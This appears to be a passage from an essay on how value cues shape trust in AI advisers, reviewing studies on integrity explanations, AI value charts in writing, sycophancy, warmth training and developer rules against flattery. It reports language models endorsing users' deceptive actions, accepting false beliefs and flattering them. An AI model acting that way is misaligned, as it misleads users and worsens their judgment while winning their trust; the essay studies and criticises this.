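In an early study, Siddharth Mehrotra and colleagues found that people trusted a software agent more when its values resembled their own. The finding extended the psychologists' theory to machines but didn't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

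A later experiment, reported in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024), came closer to that question. The researchers asked 160 people to estimate the calories in pictures of food with an AI agent's help. For each dish, people chose whether to rely on the agent or themselves. The researchers counted trust as appropriate when a person's belief about how well the agent would do matched how well it did.

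The agent's explanations expressed one of three principles:

- **Honesty:** the agent was open about what it could do and how confident it was.
- **Transparency:** it explained how it reached its decision.
- **Fairness:** it pointed out risks, such as possible biases in its data or algorithms.

People who saw the fairness explanations had appropriate trust more often than other participants. But the honesty explanations were better at building trust and restoring it after it had fallen. A company that judged the explanations by how much people trusted the agent might therefore have picked the wrong kind.

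The fairness explanations may have worked because they were informative, not because they made the agent seem principled. If an agent learned mostly from pictures of European food, a warning about this gives people a reason to doubt its estimate for a plate of dosas but not for a pizza. A plain technical notice might work just as well. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same facts about bias and presenting them as a matter of fairness to only one. Food estimates are easy to check, so the researchers could tell whether people in each group were right to rely on the agent.

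### Telling writers what an AI values

Value cues can also lower reliance, which is appropriate if they reveal a difference in values. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) studied 149 people, about half in India and half in the United States. Each wrote two short pieces, such as one about a favourite food or celebrity, or a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, which they could accept by pressing Tab. Earlier research had found that such suggestions pull Indian writers towards Western styles.

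To describe the AI's values, the researchers asked GPT-4o 15 World Values Survey questions about topics such as religion, security and the importance of family, repeating each at least ten times. They showed its usual answers as bar charts. One group of participants saw the charts before writing, a second saw them after answering the same questions, a third saw the AI's answers beside their own, and a fourth never saw the AI's answers.

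The AI supplied 36% of the text for people who saw no charts, and 24% for people who saw the charts without first answering the questions. Across all three groups that saw the charts, the AI's share was about 20% lower in relative terms, but only the fall to 24% was statistically significant. The same group wrote the most distinctive essays:

| What people did before writing | Essays with personal details | Average similarity between essays |
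|---|---|---|
| Answered questions about their own values | 39% | 0.53 |
| Saw the AI's values | 60% | 0.46 |
| Answered the questions, then saw the AI's values | 40% | 0.58 |
| Answered the questions, then saw the AI's values beside their own | 29% | 0.60 |

In the similarity column, 1 means identical. People who saw only the AI's values wrote about a small town's coveted cornbread recipe, or about an elf who delivered new pyjamas at Christmas. Other essays tended to be cheerful and vague.

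Gao and colleagues had expected the direct comparison to reduce reliance most. They suggest that it may have made the AI seem more like a person, or made people feel that the charts oversimplified their values. A simpler possibility is that answering questions about their own values before writing tired people or made them less inclined to write about themselves. The successful group differed from the people who saw no charts in two ways. It saw the charts, and it answered the questions only after writing, so some of the benefit may have come from the later questions. When people answered the questions first, the charts had no clear effect. A group that wrote before seeing the charts or the questions would help to settle this. The statistical test also treated each person's two essays as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

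Among people who saw the charts, those whose values differed more from the AI's relied on it less, mostly because of differences in social values. Salient value similarity predicts this pattern. But the researchers didn't run the same analysis for people who never saw the charts. If those people's reliance also fell as their values diverged from the AI's, they may have found its suggestions unsuitable, which they could judge without a chart.

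It is hard to tell whether the charts made reliance more *appropriate*. A question about your favourite food has no correct answer, so nobody can count how many suggestions people should have rejected. The researchers had told people that they wanted personal stories, and by that standard the cornbread recipe was an improvement. But when requesting leave, most people in every group gave a vague reason, such as a family emergency, and a boss may need nothing more.

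The charts also gave little information about the suggestions themselves, most of which were neutral on the values shown. If people became warier of all the suggestions, the charts worked more as a general reminder than as a guide to which ones to refuse. A general reminder may be enough for a writer who wants to sound like herself, but it would work poorly for checking a tax return, where the user needs to find specific errors.

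### Agreement, flattery and warmth

An assistant can seem to share someone's values just by agreeing with what they say. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that sycophantic tools strengthen people's existing biases, while people see these tools as more intelligent and more moral.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of sycophancy in personal advice. It found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In an experiment, some participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a sycophantic model. They became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. Yet they trusted that model more than a less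 sycophantic one, thought its answers were better, and were more willing to use it again.

This is a clear case of a cue that raises trust and makes reliance worse. Cameron Jones and colleagues similarly found that language models were more persuasive when they flattered people, but here the models didn't have to change anyone's mind.

A user can reasonably treat agreement from an independent adviser as evidence that she is right. Suppose she thinks she is 60% likely to be right about a yes-or-no question, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. An assistant that is right 80% of the time, whatever she thinks, will agree with her in 80% of the cases where she is right and 20% of those where she is wrong. If it agrees, she should multiply her odds by four, which gives 6 to 1, or 86%. Now suppose the assistant agrees with 95% of what she tells it, right or wrong. Its agreement is not evidence that she is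 right, so she should stay at 60%. If she mistakes the second assistant for the first, she will be 86% sure of opinions that are right only 60% of the time.

The usual measures of appropriate reliance would miss her mistake. Schemmer's two ratios count only cases where a person's first answer differs from the advice, and a sycophantic assistant produces few of those. She keeps her wrong answers and becomes more confident in them, but never switches from a right answer to a wrong one. To detect this, researchers have to measure how confident people are before and after the advice, or whether they stop looking for other opinions.

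Warmth is a more general cue, since an assistant can sound caring while disagreeing. It can be a harmful cue because training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, trained five language models to give warmer answers and then tested them on factual and medical questions. The warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals and were more likely to accept a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Training models to be cold didn't have this effect, which suggests that the warmth caused it rather than the extra training.

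A friend's kindness may be a sign that the friend will take care, but the warmer versions of these models were less accurate. A user who relied more on the warmer version would have been more exposed to errors, especially when she was upset. The result doesn't show that every friendly assistant is inaccurate, and developers may find ways to train for warmth without losing accuracy.

### When a value cue is worth having

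The students in London were estimating death rates, so they had no use for their advisers' values. The widower asking where to put his savings also needs facts, such as whether a fund lost money last year, but whether he should accept a risk of loss for a higher return depends partly on what he wants.

Suppose half of the assistants on the market put safety first and half put high returns first. A safety-first assistant has a 90% chance of recommending a fund that a cautious investor would choose on reflection, and the other kind has a 50% chance. If he picks an assistant at random, he has a 70% chance of getting suitable advice. An accurate sign of which assistants put safety first lets him raise this to 90%. If every company attaches the same sign to its assistant, his chance falls back to 70%, and he may have stopped reading the recommendations carefully.

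A sign of an adviser's values is useful if it helps people allow for those values when they weigh the advice, whether or not they share them. A filmgoer can learn a lot from a critic whose taste is reliably the opposite of hers. A cue designed only to make her feel understood doesn't show which values lie behind the advice. People seeking advice about values also don't always need agreement. Someone in the middle of a quarrel may be better off hearing how it looks to the other person.

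Many questions mix facts and values. A patient deciding on an operation needs to know how often it succeeds and whether a longer life would be worth giving up her garden. An assistant could answer these parts separately and state which priorities it assumed in the second. She could then correct those assumptions without treating them as evidence about the success rate.

Honesty is a partial exception because it bears on every factual answer. A user has good reason to prefer an assistant that doesn't try to mislead her. But an honest assistant can be mistaken, and an assistant can easily say "I value honesty" without being honest. Gao and colleagues note that language models don't express consistent values from one situation to another, so a model's answers to a questionnaire may be a poor guide to its advice. A tester would learn more from a few hundred of its recommendations, just as some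 people judged the Forest Service by whether it acted on its values.

### Principles about flattery and dependence

Developers have published rules about some of these cues. In the 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, which described how its models should behave, OpenAI instructed them not to flatter users or always agree with them. On objective questions, the facts in an answer were not supposed to change with the user's phrasing. On subjective ones, a model could explain its assumptions and reasoning. This distinction is close to the one between questions on which a value cue can and can't help.

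Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also rules out flattery and covers dependence in more detail. Under it, whether reliance on Claude is acceptable depends largely on whether the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but doing all the work for someone who does want to learn would be a disservice. When people turn to Claude for emotional support, the constitution recommends that Claude provide it while helping them find other sources. In late 2025, OpenAI's document similarly discouraged language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

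Anthropic's standard resembles Baier's moral test, since both depend on what a person would think of an arrangement if she understood it. But Anthropic's standard doesn't determine whether reliance is appropriate case by case. A programmer might endorse her reliance on an assistant after long reflection and still accept a line of code with a security flaw.

These documents are themselves shared-value cues. The widower may be glad to read that his assistant's developer disapproves of flattery, but he can't tell from the document whether the training worked. OpenAI's rule about objective questions at least suggests a simple test. A user could ask the assistant how much tax he owes, then ask again in a fresh conversation and add that he is sure it's under £400. If the figure changes, the assistant's agreement with him about tax is very weak evidence that he is right.
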